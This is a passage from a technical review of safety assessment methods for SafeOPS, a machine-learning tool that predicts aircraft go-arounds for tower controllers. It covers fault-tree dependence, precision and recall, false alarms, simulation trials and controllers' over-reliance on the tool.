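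The scores for available time do not fully support the conclusion either. Abate and Humm write that both controllers expected a moderate increase in time for separation work, but one of them had marked a minor reduction. Elsewhere they call that controller's view partly inconsistent, because the same person reported almost no distraction. But the two answers are compatible, because planning for a predicted go-around can take time without drawing a controller away from anything urgent. The other controller similarly wrote that active planning takes more capacity than keeping a loose "plan B" in mind.

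The same controller raised several harms in written comments:

- The tool might lead the controller to use non-standard instructions "a little more often", and these can cause misunderstandings.
- Telling pilots early what to do in case of a go-around might influence their decision whether to make one.
- A false alarm would cost time and capacity for nothing.

None of these requires the controller to misuse the tool. The second could weaken the go-around, which Abate and Humm count as a barrier. The only drawbacks they list are overconfidence in the forecasts and cancelled take-offs.

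The ratings are also predictions of behaviour, because none of the controllers had worked with the tool. Mehadhebi describes a case at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in which discussions with controllers alone would have misled the assessors. A computer model of runway crossings indicated that an alert for controllers tended to come after the pilot had seen the intruder and reacted, but controllers could still believe that they had resolved the conflict. A conventional review had found the risk acceptable, whereas the computer analysis found it unacceptable because the pilots' reactions depended on visibility and the weather at Schiphol is often poor.

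People may find it even harder to predict their own over-reliance, since someone who has stopped checking may not realise it. The ratings are still useful for finding possible effects and choosing what to test, but they can't establish that a harm is rare.

### When one failure makes another more likely

AIM's calculations assume that contributing factors at the same level are independent, meaning that one failure does not change the chance of another. Reliance on a tool can make this assumption false.

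In the invented tree, the pilot or driver overlooks 10% of wrong clearances. If the controller believes a false prediction and tells the driver that the next aircraft is going around, the driver may look less carefully up the approach path. If drivers overlook half of the wrong clearances that result from false predictions, the final figure rises from 0.025% to about 0.045%. That is higher than the 0.03% without the tool, so the tool now weakens the barrier, even though the controller gives fewer wrong clearances with it.

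Poor visibility could link failures in a similar way. It is one reason pilots go around, so false predictions may be more common in fog, when pilots are also less able to see a vehicle on the runway. AIM's 3% failure rate for pilots and drivers is an average over all conditions and may be too low for poor visibility.

The most important link is between the tool's warnings and the controller's readiness, because a controller may prepare less for a go-around when no warning appears. An analyst might miss this link by treating the tool and the controller as two separate ways of anticipating a go-around, joined by an AND gate. The model then multiplies their failure probabilities, so adding the tool can never raise the calculated probability that both fail.

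In SafeOPS, even a small drop in controllers' readiness could cancel the tool's benefit, because the tool warns of only about a fifth of go-arounds. In the earlier illustration, controllers miss 1% of events unaided and 0.1% when warned. If their readiness stayed the same, the tool would reduce the overall miss rate to 0.82%. But if they missed just over 1.2% of the go-arounds that came without a warning, the overall miss rate would return to 1%.

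Abate and Humm acknowledge that the tool's silence could make a controller too confident of a landing. They reply that controllers always keep several plans in mind and would receive training on what the predictions mean. They also propose written guidance forbidding its use to predict landings. They consider such overconfidence a misuse of the tool and highly unlikely.

Training and guidance may well reduce the problem. But pilots go around on only one to three approaches in a thousand, so an aircraft without a warning nearly always lands, and a controller who had begun to rely on the absence of a warning would rarely find it misleading. EUROCONTROL's go-around study ranks defensive controlling, which includes planning for a possible go-around, among the most effective barriers against these conflicts. Over-reliance on the tool would weaken that habit. Abate and Humm warn that a version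 of the tool that caught more go-arounds would bring larger benefits but also a risk that controllers take the absence of a warning as confirmation that the aircraft will land.

Analysts can include misuse in the tree, since an error can be common even if it is classed as misuse. Mehadhebi's team in France did this for its new control system, separately marking functions that might increase risk "when improperly used". The team added these marks while controllers were trying out prototypes and used them to design training and working methods.

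Abate and Humm acknowledge that their numbers are limited because they assumed the AIM templates were accurate and complete, and had no tool mature enough for controllers to test. As a next step, they suggest that an air traffic provider's safety team estimate the missing error rates. The team would start from a typical rate for each kind of task and increase it for conditions such as time pressure or fatigue. Abate and Humm expect the tool to help mainly by easing such conditions, but a fair estimate would also have to include reliance on the tool as a condition that can increase errors.

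An assessor can keep AIM without assuming independence here by splitting the branch for an unprepared controller into go-arounds with a warning and go-arounds without one, each with its own failure rate. Expert judgement can provide only a first guess at those rates. Abate and Humm call for measuring them in simulations where controllers handle traffic with and without the tool while researchers count how often each barrier fails.

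## Measuring the tool's false alarms, misses and warning time

To split the fault tree into go-arounds with and without a warning, an assessor has to know how many there are of each. The assessor can count them by running the tool on recorded flights before any controller sees it, and can also measure how many warnings are false and how early the correct ones come.

It is best to measure false alarms, misses and warning time early, because controllers who act on a warning change the outcome. Suppose the tool predicts a go-around while a departing aircraft is waiting on the runway. If the controller keeps it there, the arriving aircraft has to go around, even if its pilots would otherwise have landed. The records then show a go-around, so a false alarm looks like a correct prediction. In SafeOPS's assessment of its own tool, *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept*, Beller,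 Kurth and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that classifying such cases afterwards would take a detailed investigation.

Conflict-detection tools have the opposite problem, because controllers resolve nearly all conflicts and a correct warning can then look false in the recordings. FAA engineers therefore shift recorded flights in time to create conflicts between aircraft that never met. Paglione (2005) favours recorded traffic because it preserves the real-world errors that affect a tool, and recommends repeating the test after software changes. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) instead replayed each simulation run without the pilots' inputs after the alert, then checked how close the two aircraft would have come.

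### Why overall accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool gets right, including those where nothing happened and the tool gave no warning. When events are rare, these uneventful cases make up almost the whole score. If pilots go around on 3 approaches in 1,000, a tool that never gives a warning is 99.7% accurate.

The FAA's conflict probe shows the same effect. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, analysed a test on time-shifted traffic from the Chicago en-route centre. The probe was 94.8% accurate, but only 24.5% of its alerts were true. The test covered about 11,000 encounters, in which two aircraft came within 30 miles and 5,000 feet of each other. The published rates imply that the probe missed about two of roughly 190 real conflicts and gave some 570 false alarms. A probe that never gave an alert would have been more accurate, at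 over 98%.

Accuracy also depends on which cases the testers include. Controllers have no interest in two aircraft 24 miles apart horizontally and 3,000 feet apart vertically, but the tool gets credit for each such pair when it gives no alert. When Rein and colleagues removed all credit for correctly giving no alert, the Chicago score fell from 94.8% to 24.4%.

Precision and recall leave correct silence out:

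**precision = correct warnings / all warnings**

**recall = correct warnings / all real events**

The tool's miss rate, m in the earlier formula, is 1 minus recall.

Both measures still depend on what counts as an event. Two aircraft that pass just over five miles apart at the same level are not in conflict under the en-route rule, but many controllers would watch them. In a similar test on Washington traffic, the best precision was 20% under the strict rule and 35% when analysts counted close passes as partial conflicts.

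Rein and colleagues also looked for the accuracy above which automation helps people. They pooled 34 comparisons from 12 studies and found a break-even point of 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Only one of the studies involved air traffic control, and all the harmful effects came from two studies by the same research group. The studies also differed in whether their accuracy figures included the times the automation was correctly silent. Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between precision and performance, so an assessor can't use this work to set a minimum accuracy.

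### The SafeOPS results

SafeOPS trained its models on 646 days of aircraft position broadcasts and weather reports from two large European airports. The first airport had 377,712 approaches and 1,237 go-arounds, and the second had 227,044 approaches and 646 go-arounds. The inputs included the aircraft's speed and rate of descent, its deviation from the runway centreline, the wind, and the gap to the aircraft ahead. Beller and colleagues list results for predictions made at four distances from the runway. The times below assume a speed of 150 knots.

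| Distance | Time to runway | Airport 1 precision | Airport 1 recall | Airport 2 precision | Airport 2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | 48 seconds | 88.5% | 40.5% | 88.0% | 34.1% |
| 4 nautical miles | 1 min 36 s | 91.2% | 25.1% | 87.1% | 20.9% |
| 6 nautical miles | 2 min 24 s | 78.5% | 20.6% | 90.9% | 7.8% |
| 8 nautical miles | 3 min 12 s | 90.2% | 15.0% | 70.0% | 5.4% |

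For the second airport at four miles, the tool's precision rounds to 0.87 and its recall to 0.21. If pilots go around on 3 approaches in 1,000, then 100,000 approaches include 300 go-arounds. The tool predicts 0.21 × 300 = 63 of them. Those 63 make up 87% of its warnings, so it gives about 72 warnings, of which about 9 are false.

| | Go-around | Landing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 63 | 9 | 72 |
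| No warning | 237 | 99,691 | 99,928 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

The records for this airport contain about 350 approaches a day, so 100,000 approaches take a little over nine months. The whole tower would get one warning about every four days and one false alarm a month. Go-arounds without a warning would happen on most days.

These percentages come from few events, and match a test set of 129 go-arounds at the second airport, a fifth of the total recorded there. At four miles they correspond to 27 correct warnings out of 31, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 95%. At eight miles they correspond to seven out of ten. The differences in precision between distances therefore mean little, but the rise in recall as the aircraft gets closer is too large to be chance.

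An assessor should ask for the raw counts, which also help to expose misprints. The published table says the tool at the first airport correctly gave no warning for 99.89% of landings at six miles. That implies about 110 false alarms per 100,000 approaches and a precision below 40%, but the same table lists 78%. Two digits were probably swapped, since 99.98% would fit the listed precision.

Humm and Abate (2022), in *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, suggest that an earlier version of the tool missed so many go-arounds because position data came only about every ten seconds, weather reports came every 20 minutes, and nothing in the data indicated why a controller might order a go-around. Controllers don't need a warning of their own decisions, so an assessor should leave out go-arounds that controllers order when calculating recall. The earlier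 version had a recall of 43% at four miles at the first airport, compared with 25% in the later evaluation, so an assessor should check that the figures belong to the version that controllers will use.

### When the tool gives no warning

Without the tool, an approach has a 0.30% chance of ending in a go-around. If the tool gives no warning at four miles, the chance is 0.24% (237 in 99,928), so the controller has to be almost as ready for a go-around as before. Beller and colleagues therefore rule out using the absence of a warning to decide whether to clear an aircraft to line up or take off.

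The published results could give a different impression, because they also list a "precision" of 99.8% for landings. Predicting a landing every time would score 99.7%. Even specialists can confuse misses with false alarms. Humm and Abate write that for every eight go-arounds the tool labels correctly, one approach labelled as a landing will end in a go-around. Their own counts for the second airport give 27 or 28 such misses, not one, and the eight-to-one ratio fits the false alarms instead.

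Humm and Abate describe a tactical conflict-detection tool as assuring the controller that there are no potential conflicts when it displays no warnings. A controller used to such a tool might mistakenly take the absence of a go-around warning as assurance that there will be no go-around.

The figures below show how much more tempting it would be for controllers to rely on the absence of an alert if the tool were better. They again assume 300 go-arounds per 100,000 approaches and few false alarms.

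| Recall | Go-arounds without a warning | Chance of a go-around when the tool is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 237 | 1 in 420 |
| 60% | 120 | 1 in 830 |
| 90% | 30 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 99% | 3 | 1 in 33,000 |

At 90% recall, an aircraft with no warning is about a tenth as likely to go around as the average arrival, so controllers would have some reason to expect it to land. But at the second airport, an aircraft would still go around without a warning about every nine or ten days.

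### Days unlike the training records

Precision changes with the base rate, the share of approaches that end in a go-around, even if the tool distinguishes go-arounds from landings equally well. Suppose it still catches 21% of go-arounds and gives a false warning for about 9 in 100,000 landings. If pilots go around on only 1 approach in 1,000, precision falls to about 69%. On stormy days with 30 go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, it rises to about 99%. But the absence of a warning is less reassuring on those days, because 2.4% of the aircraft without one also go around, ten times the usual share.

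Recall and the false-alarm rate are also likely to change when weather or traffic differs from that in the training records, and an average over 646 days can hide this. A test set of 129 go-arounds includes few from any one kind of weather, so the assessor may need several more years of records to get separate figures for fog, strong crosswinds or a new approach procedure.

The test flights should also come from a later period than the training flights. If developers pick test flights at random from the same days as the training flights, both sets share the same weather and traffic. The SafeOPS inputs even include the number of go-arounds at the airport in the previous 10, 30 and 60 minutes. Testing on a later period gives a better idea of how the tool will perform once conditions have changed.

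Tools that extrapolate flight paths also have trouble on unusual days. In the Chicago test, the analysts left out encounters in which an aircraft was well off its route. Including them lowered precision from 24.5% to 12%. Leaving them out removes alerts caused by outdated routes, but 12% may be closer to what controllers would see in bad weather.

### Measuring warning time

A correct prediction can come too late to help. In the Washington tests, the conflict probe gave an alert for almost every conflict, so the analysts counted late alerts as misses. An assessor can do the same by first deciding how much time the controller needs, then counting any warning that leaves less time as a miss.

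For go-arounds, the times in the SafeOPS table are upper limits, because pilots may break off the landing before they reach the runway. If a warning comes at two miles and the aircraft starts to climb at one, the controller has only 24 seconds' notice of the climb. The warning may still save the controller more time, since the crew may report the go-around late. The useful measure is therefore the time between the warning and when the controller would otherwise have learned of the go-around from the radar, the window or the radio.

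Separate figures for each distance also don't show what a controller would see if the tool updated its prediction during the approach. The second airport's results correspond to 3 false alarms at eight miles, 1 at six, 4 at four and 6 at two. Some of these may involve the same aircraft, so between 6 and 14 aircraft would have had a false warning at some point. An assessor should score each approach as a whole and count how often a warning appears then disappears. The controllers Humm and Abate interviewed wanted a warning to stay until the aircraft landed or went around, but also wanted an instant update if the prediction changed.

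Conflict tools can reduce false alarms by displaying uncertain conflicts later. Willems and colleagues describe an older rule in the FAA's probe that displays a certain conflict 20 minutes ahead and the least likely ones 10 minutes ahead. A newer rule keeps the 20 minutes for a certain conflict but allows only 8 minutes for one with a 90% likelihood and about 4 for the least likely. Some of the uncertain conflicts will have disappeared by then, but the controller has less time to deal with those that remain.

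### Choosing when to warn

The designers of a learned tool choose a threshold, the probability above which it displays a warning. Suppose lowering the threshold raised recall to 60% and cut precision to 20%. Out of 100,000 approaches, the tool would warn correctly of 180 go-arounds and give 720 false alarms. The second airport would get about three warnings a day.

If a correct warning brings a benefit B and a false one has a cost C, a warning is worthwhile at a probability p when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. This gives:

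**threshold = C / (B + C)**

The probability threshold for warning should be 50% if a false alarm does as much harm as a correct warning does good, and 90% if a false alarm does nine times as much harm.

The cost depends on what the departing aircraft is doing when the warning appears. Beller and colleagues describe three cases:

- If the aircraft is already taking off, the controller can use the time to brief the arriving pilots on a different go-around route. They can still land if the warning is false, so little is lost.
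- If it is on the runway but has no take-off clearance, holding it there forces the arriving aircraft to go around. A false alarm then causes a go-around and wastes a landing slot.
- If it has not yet entered the runway, keeping it off costs one departure slot.

A single threshold treats all of these as equal.

Humm and Abate interviewed nine controllers in four-hour workshops. The controllers wanted a simple alert and no percentages. They would look at the aircraft's label for only a few seconds and would not try to remember a changing number. They found percentages hard to interpret, and a number next to the call sign could be mistaken for part of it.

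Showing controllers a percentage would often not change what they did. When the researchers asked them to consider a warning with a probability close to 100% and one with 50% or less, controllers said they would usually hold the departing aircraft in either case, because safety comes before capacity. In good weather, with two aircraft in the same wake-turbulence category, they might let it go and watch closely. A doubtful warning can therefore reduce capacity as much as a near-certain one while being right far less often, which is a strong reason for a high warning threshold.

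Humm and Abate recommend displaying a warning only when a go-around is highly likely. Controllers wanted to know as early as possible, ideally from eight miles out, but Humm and Abate put accuracy ahead of early warning. This means accepting many misses, which is reasonable as long as controllers stay ready for go-arounds without a warning. They get no warnings today, so a miss leaves them no worse off.

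The controllers differed in how much false alarms worried them. Some said it was "not a real problem" if an aircraft landed after the tool had predicted a go-around, because go-arounds currently always surprise them. Others wanted to be able to switch the tool off if its predictions were poor.

### Whether controllers start to ignore alerts

Frequent false alarms may lead people to ignore true ones, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in US en-route centres and 44% of those around airports were nuisances, meaning they needed no action. They based this on how long the alerts lasted, how often controllers responded and when. An alert can be a nuisance even if its prediction is right, for example when the controller has already dealt with the conflict.

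In some systems, a much larger share of alerts is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of short-term conflict alerts in West African upper airspace. Expert reviewers judged 313 of the 315 alerts to be false.

One remedy is to suppress alerts. Humm and Abate cite guidance that controllers must be able to turn off low-altitude warnings for aircraft that report a wrong altitude or are flying a visual approach. An FAA analysis of conflict and low-altitude alerts also recommended better ways to suppress them. But suppression can hide true alerts too, so an assessor should count any real event hidden this way as a miss.

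The best field evidence on the cry-wolf effect is from Wickens, Rice and colleagues' *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009). They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took and whether the aircraft lost separation. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

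This is good evidence that controllers can tolerate many false conflict alerts, because it comes from real traffic. They may not treat every tool this way, though. The comparison covered only five facilities, and controllers who had already seen a conflict did not need to trust the alert. A go-around warning is harder to check, so controllers may have to judge it mainly by how often it has been right.

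### The FAA's conflict-probe experiment

Willems and colleagues studied how reliable a conflict probe must be before controllers will accept its alerts on their main radar display. In US en-route centres, these alerts normally appear on a second display meant for an assisting controller. A controller working alone in heavy traffic may hardly look at that display.

Eight certified controllers, with an average of 26 years' experience, each worked alone through twelve 50-minute runs. They handled high-altitude traffic that was based on recordings from the Indianapolis centre and peaked at 125% of the level at which traffic managers are normally alerted. The alerts appeared either on both displays or only on the second one. Some runs used the existing prediction software and others an improved version.

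The researchers also planned to vary reliability across five levels, from 60% to 86%, by changing the safety margins around each predicted path. The simulator did not pass on these settings, so every run used the same wide margins. The team found the error only during the analysis, when the results did not improve with reliability as expected. Most of the analyses therefore use six of the twelve runs, and the experiment can't show how much reliability is enough.

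It does give useful evidence about where to put the alerts. It reports 22 cases in which a controller cleared an aircraft to a new level and later took back all or part of the clearance because of other traffic. The correction took 25.6 seconds on average with an alert on the radar display and 62.6 seconds without one. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each would close about nine miles in those 37 extra seconds. In another 12 cases, controllers entered a level, saw an alert and entered a different one about six seconds later, before telling the pilot. These numbers are small, and the correction times cover only mistakes that controllers fixed.

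Controllers reported many nuisance alerts only when the radar display showed alerts from the older software, and they found those alerts the most distracting. But the older version showed yellow alerts, which marked aircraft whose safety margins overlapped even though their predicted paths stayed far enough apart. The improved version put only red alerts on the radar display, so removing the yellow alerts may have helped as much as the better predictions did. Observers also rated controllers slightly lower on planning ahead and awareness when the improved alerts were on the radar display. This possible drawback needs its own test.

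Several controllers still wanted some warning of close passes, at distances from 5.5 to 8 miles. One noticed two aircraft that would pass about six miles apart and asked aloud why they weren't red. The probe had marked them in yellow, but only on the second display. The radar display correctly showed no warning under the five-mile rule, but the controller took this for a miss. Assessors should therefore agree with controllers on which events deserve a warning before calculating precision and recall.

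## Simulating the work with and without the tool

Recorded flights can show how often a go-around warning would be right, but not what a controller would do about it. Testing that requires controllers to handle the same traffic with and without the tool. In 2022, SafeOPS ran a comparison of this kind with five tower controllers and a simulator simple enough to run on an office laptop. Beller and colleagues describe the design and results.

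### Building matched scenarios

Each simulated scenario with the tool is matched to a baseline scenario and adds only the warning. The assessor has to decide what the pilots would do if the controller gave them no new instructions, since this determines whether the warning is correct. SafeOPS compared scenarios with a correct warning to a go-around without the tool, and scenarios with a false warning to an ordinary landing.

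In the simulation, two aircraft were approaching the same runway five miles apart, and a third was waiting to take off from it between their landings. Each run started with the second arrival seven miles from the runway, flying at 135 knots. If it went around, it began to climb 0.9 miles from the runway, shortly after the departing aircraft had left the ground. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, a later paper on the same trial by Beller, Özer and colleagues, identifies the airport as Munich. The departure and go-around routes there both lead straight ahead, then turn left towards the same radio beacon.

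The team chose a situation in which the tool should help. Traffic was dense, and visibility was too poor for controllers to separate aircraft by eye. The controllers picked the 0.9-mile point because the two aircraft would then fly at about the same speed and end up closest together. Testing such a situation is a sensible way to find out whether a tool can help at all, but the results don't describe an average go-around. The controllers said that visibility is this poor only 20 to 25% of the time, and that in better weather they would separate the aircraft visually and use the warning only to stay aware of the situation.

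The departing aircraft was either a medium twin-engine type or a heavy four-engine one. Warnings came at two, four or six miles and were either correct or false. These combinations made 12 scenarios with the tool, to compare with four reference scenarios. For false warnings at four miles, the team reused the figures from the correct ones, because by then the controller had ordered a go-around and the pilots' intentions no longer mattered.

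SafeOPS held four workshops of four hours each between May and September 2022, plus one for debriefing. The controller watched an imitation radar picture on a television in a conference room and gave instructions, which an operator entered into the simulator. Each run took four to five minutes. The team had to stage the go-arounds because, at three per 1,000 approaches, a controller would see only one in about 25 hours of simulation. False alarms at four miles are even rarer, and the first would take more than 800 hours to appear.

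### Choosing the measures in advance

Beller and colleagues used ten measures:

- **Separation:** the smallest vertical distance while the aircraft were less than three miles apart, the smallest horizontal distance while they were less than 300 metres apart in height, and whether the controller had to act immediately to keep them apart.
- **Wake turbulence:** how far above or below a heavy aircraft's path the lighter one crossed it, and whether it entered the zone reaching 300 metres below that path.
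- **Resilience:** the controller's total number of coordinating actions, the number after a go-around had begun with both aircraft in the air, and the number of go-arounds along a route the pilots had not prepared for.
- **Capacity:** whether the departing aircraft used its planned gap, and whether the arriving aircraft landed.

Each measure had a success criterion, such as a larger minimum distance with the tool than without it. Setting these criteria before the runs keeps an assessor from choosing whichever measures turn out well. The SafeOPS team submitted its plan in advance but did not publish it, and later merged three counts of coordinating actions into one. The team disclosed this change, so readers can judge whether it matters.

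The team scored the tool as meeting five criteria, partly meeting three and failing both capacity criteria. These totals make the case for the tool look broader than it is. The three separation measures all describe the same encounter, so preventing one conflict satisfies all three. The team also scored the tool as partly successful at reducing wake-turbulence infringements, although none had occurred without it.

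### Results by warning distance

These are the results with a medium-sized departing aircraft. The notice times follow from the speed of 135 knots.

| If the pilots were going to go around | No tool | Warning at 2 miles | Warning at 4 miles | Warning at 6 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the climb | None | 29 seconds | 83 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Smallest vertical distance within 3 miles | 0 m | 0 m | 1,042 m | 1,057 m |
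| Immediate action needed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Total coordinating actions | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Actions after the go-around began | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Planned departure gap used | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

| If the pilots were going to land | No tool | Warning at 2 miles | Warning at 4 miles | Warning at 6 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft landed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total coordinating actions | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
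| Actions after the go-around began | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Planned departure gap used | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Without the tool, the go-around led to a loss of separation. The rules the team applied require three miles horizontally or 300 metres vertically. At one point the aircraft were at the same height and less than three miles apart, and the smallest horizontal distance was 2.1 miles. With a heavy departing aircraft, the smallest distances were 2.6 miles horizontally and 78 metres vertically, again below both minima.

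A warning at two miles came too late to change anything. In this scenario the departing aircraft gets its take-off clearance when the arriving one is 2.7 miles out, so by two miles the controller can no longer hold it on the ground. The vertical distance with a heavy departing aircraft rose from 78 to 85 metres, which the team rightly treated as no change. For the medium-sized case without the tool, the later paper gives 48 metres and the original report gives 0, so differences of a few metres mean little.

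The team had expected controllers to use such a late warning to brief the arriving pilots on a different go-around route, but the later paper lists no such briefing among their actions. The controllers cleared the aircraft to land, waited for the pilots to report the go-around and then turned it away, as they did without the tool. They had said in earlier workshops that a warning at two miles would still improve their awareness, but none of the ten measures could detect such an improvement.

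**Four miles.** The departing aircraft was on the runway without a take-off clearance. The controllers kept it there, ordered the arriving aircraft to go around because the runway was blocked, and cleared the take-off once the arriving aircraft had turned away. If the warning was right, this prevented the loss of separation, and the pilots did not have to fly an unprepared route. The measure has only two values, so the departing aircraft counts as having used its gap even though it left later than planned.

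**At six miles**, the departing aircraft had not yet entered the runway, and the controllers kept it off. The arriving aircraft could therefore still land if the warning was wrong. A correct warning prevented the loss of separation, as at four miles, but the controllers lost the planned departure gap either way.

A warning's usefulness therefore depends on which clearances the controller has already given. In this scenario, a warning at three miles would probably have the same effect as one at four, and a warning at 2.5 miles the same effect as one at two. At an airport with different spacing, the limits would be different. An assessor should record the clearances as well as the distance at which each warning appears.

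### The cost of a false warning

A false warning at four miles caused a go-around by an aircraft that would otherwise have landed. Abate and Humm had not listed this drawback in SafeOPS's *Integrated Risk Framework*. The simulation was useful here because the controllers had to decide what to do with an aircraft already on the runway.

Beller and colleagues conclude that false warnings reduce capacity and can add work, but do not affect safety. The two aircraft in their simulation stayed well apart, but each run ended when the tower controller handed the traffic over, and the simulator contained no other aircraft. In dense traffic, an approach controller has to find room for the aircraft to try landing again, while its pilots handle a busy, unplanned climb. A simulation that includes the approach controller could show whether this creates new conflicts.

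Beller and colleagues suggest estimating the revenue lost through reduced capacity, then using it to set a minimum precision for the tool. At four miles, the earlier comparison of benefit and cost applies, with a lost landing as the cost of a false alarm. Better precision reduces these losses and would eliminate them if the tool were always right. At six miles, every warning costs a departure gap. If p is the precision, B the benefit of a correct warning and G the cost of a lost gap, the warnings are worthwhile on average only if:

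**p × B > G**

If avoiding the conflict is worth less than the gap, no level of precision makes the warning worthwhile.

### Averaging over right and wrong warnings

To combine the two cases, Beller and colleagues weighted them by the tool's precision, which is 87% at four miles. A correct warning there saved one action after the go-around began, while a false one added two. Over the whole scenario, a correct warning saved two actions and a false one added one. The average savings per warning are:

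**after the go-around began: (0.87 × 1) − (0.13 × 2) = 0.61 actions**

**in total: (0.87 × 2) − (0.13 × 1) = 1.61 actions**

At six miles, the published average for the total is 0.82, from (0.91 × 1) − (0.09 × 1). The second term subtracts an extra action for false warnings, but the team's table lists six actions both with and without the tool, so the average should be 0.91. The mistake makes the tool look only slightly worse, but it shows why an assessor should recalculate averages from the raw counts.

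The way the team counted actions matters more. The later paper describes much the same tactics but counts fewer actions, for example six instead of nine for a go-around without the tool. Applying the same precision figures to both sets of counts gives these average savings per warning:

| Actions saved per warning | Original counts | Later counts |
|---|---|---|
| Total, 4 miles | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| After the go-around began, 4 miles | 0.61 | 1.61 |
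| Total, 6 miles | 0.91 (published as 0.82) | 0.91 |
| After the go-around began, 6 miles | 2.73 | 1.82 |

In the original counts, a warning at six miles saves more than four times as many actions after the go-around begins as a warning at four miles, but in the later counts the two save nearly the same number. An assessor should define what counts as an action before the first run, and preferably have two people count independently from recordings.

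The original report is also inconsistent about unprepared go-around routes. According to the main results, the pilots flew one after a correct warning at two miles, but the appendix lists none.

Averages per warning leave out the go-arounds that the tool doesn't predict. In the earlier example of 100,000 approaches, the tool gives 63 correct warnings and 9 false ones at four miles, and misses 237 go-arounds. If every case played out as in the simulation, the correct warnings would save 126 actions and the false ones would add 9. The net saving is 117 actions over 300 go-arounds, or about 0.4 per go-around. The tool would also prevent 63 losses of separation and leave the other 237 as they were, provided controllers handled those go-arounds as well as they do now.

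### What the trial could not find

SafeOPS did not test that condition. The team simulated no go-arounds that the tool missed, because it assumed they would be the same as go-arounds without the tool. The tool misses four out of five go-arounds, and the assumption rules out over-reliance in all of them. Beller and colleagues acknowledge that skill loss and misuse of the tool to predict landings could make the assumption wrong, and leave both to long-term studies. Trials in which the tool fails without warning could test for misuse sooner.

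The controllers also knew before each run whether the aircraft would go around, so the trial can't show how often they would notice a go-around in time, with or without a warning. It provides none of the miss rates needed to tell whether the tool strengthens the barrier. It does show what controllers can achieve once they have noticed a warning and decided to act on it.

The controllers knew the outcome in advance, which may have made their results without the tool unrealistically good. In real traffic, pilots may take tens of seconds to report a go-around, and a controller who expects one can react faster. The trial may therefore understate how much a correct warning helps. An assessor could avoid this by mixing staged go-arounds with many ordinary landings, in an order the controllers don't know.

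Beller and colleagues write that the simulations demonstrate controllers' willingness to use uncertain predictions, but in the later paper they say they assumed this willingness. The later description fits the trial better, because the team had programmed each warning in advance and held the workshops to work out tactics for it. The controllers had heard how accurate the tool was, but had never experienced its false alarms or misses in daily work.

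All five controllers agreed on the tactics, which is some evidence that the tactics are reasonable. But five people who work out a tactic together may behave more alike than they would alone in a tower. The results give one set of figures per scenario, not one per controller, so they don't show how much reaction times or decisions would vary between controllers. Only two aircraft were on the screen, so a warning could not distract the controllers from other traffic.

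### Statistical simulations

The five controllers handled only a narrow range of conditions: no wind, a fixed weight and speed for each aircraft type, and the same starting point for every uninstructed go-around. The Munich group therefore planned to program the controllers' tactics into the simulator, so that software could repeat the scenario many times while varying such conditions.

The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly runs the scenario with random values for the weights, speeds and reaction times, and counts how often something goes wrong. Estimating a small probability p with a typical error of 10% takes about 100/p runs, or 100 million runs for an event that happens once in a million cases. Landing certification involves probability limits between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million, according to *Efficient Estimation of Probability of Exceeding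 Performance Limits*.

Subset simulation reaches rare events in stages. The computer might first run 1,000 random cases and keep the 100 in which the aircraft come closest together. It then makes small random changes to those cases to create 1,000 new ones that are at least as close, and again keeps the closest 100. Each stage has a probability of 10%, so six stages reach events with a probability of one in a million:

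**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001**

This takes about 6,000 runs. The cases within a stage resemble one another, so the estimate is less precise than it would be if they were independent, but the method still saves a very large number of runs.

Beller, Özer and colleagues used this method to estimate the risk of losses of separation and traffic alarms over a wider range of conditions in *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (2024). They confirmed that when the model predicts a go-around, the new procedure could increase the distance between the aircraft and avoid losses of separation that occur with the current one. This makes it less likely that the benefit in the workshops came from one favorable choice of weights and speeds.

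The finding applies only when the tool gives a warning, so it doesn't show what happens in the go-arounds the tool misses. More runs can't settle that, because the assessor has to specify how a controller behaves when the tool gives no warning. Monte Carlo simulations can include a controller who works with an alert. *Safety Risk Assessment by Monte Carlo Simulation of Complex Safety Critical Operations*, for example, simulates a runway that taxiing aircraft sometimes cross, with a system that warns the controller of impending incursions.

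An assessor could use the go-around simulation in a similar way before having any data on over-reliance. The computer would rerun the go-arounds that came without a warning, with the simulated controller reacting 5, 10 or 20 seconds later than in the reference scenario. The results would show how long a delay cancels the benefit of the correct warnings, and so how small a change in reaction time an experiment with real controllers must be able to detect.

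## Testing for over-reliance

The SafeOPS simulations left out the go-arounds that the tool would miss, because the team assumed controllers would handle them as they do today. An assessor can test this assumption by having the tool fail when controllers do not expect it to, and comparing how they respond with how other controllers handle the same event without the tool. Researchers have run related experiments since at least 1989. In some, people handled an event worse when an aid missed it than when they had no aid, but in others they did little or no worse.

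### Wrong advice and silent failures

A controller who relies too much on a tool may follow wrong advice, for example by giving a pilot a suggested heading that leads towards another aircraft. Psychologists call this an error of commission. The controller may also overlook a conflict because the tool does not display it, which they call an error of omission.

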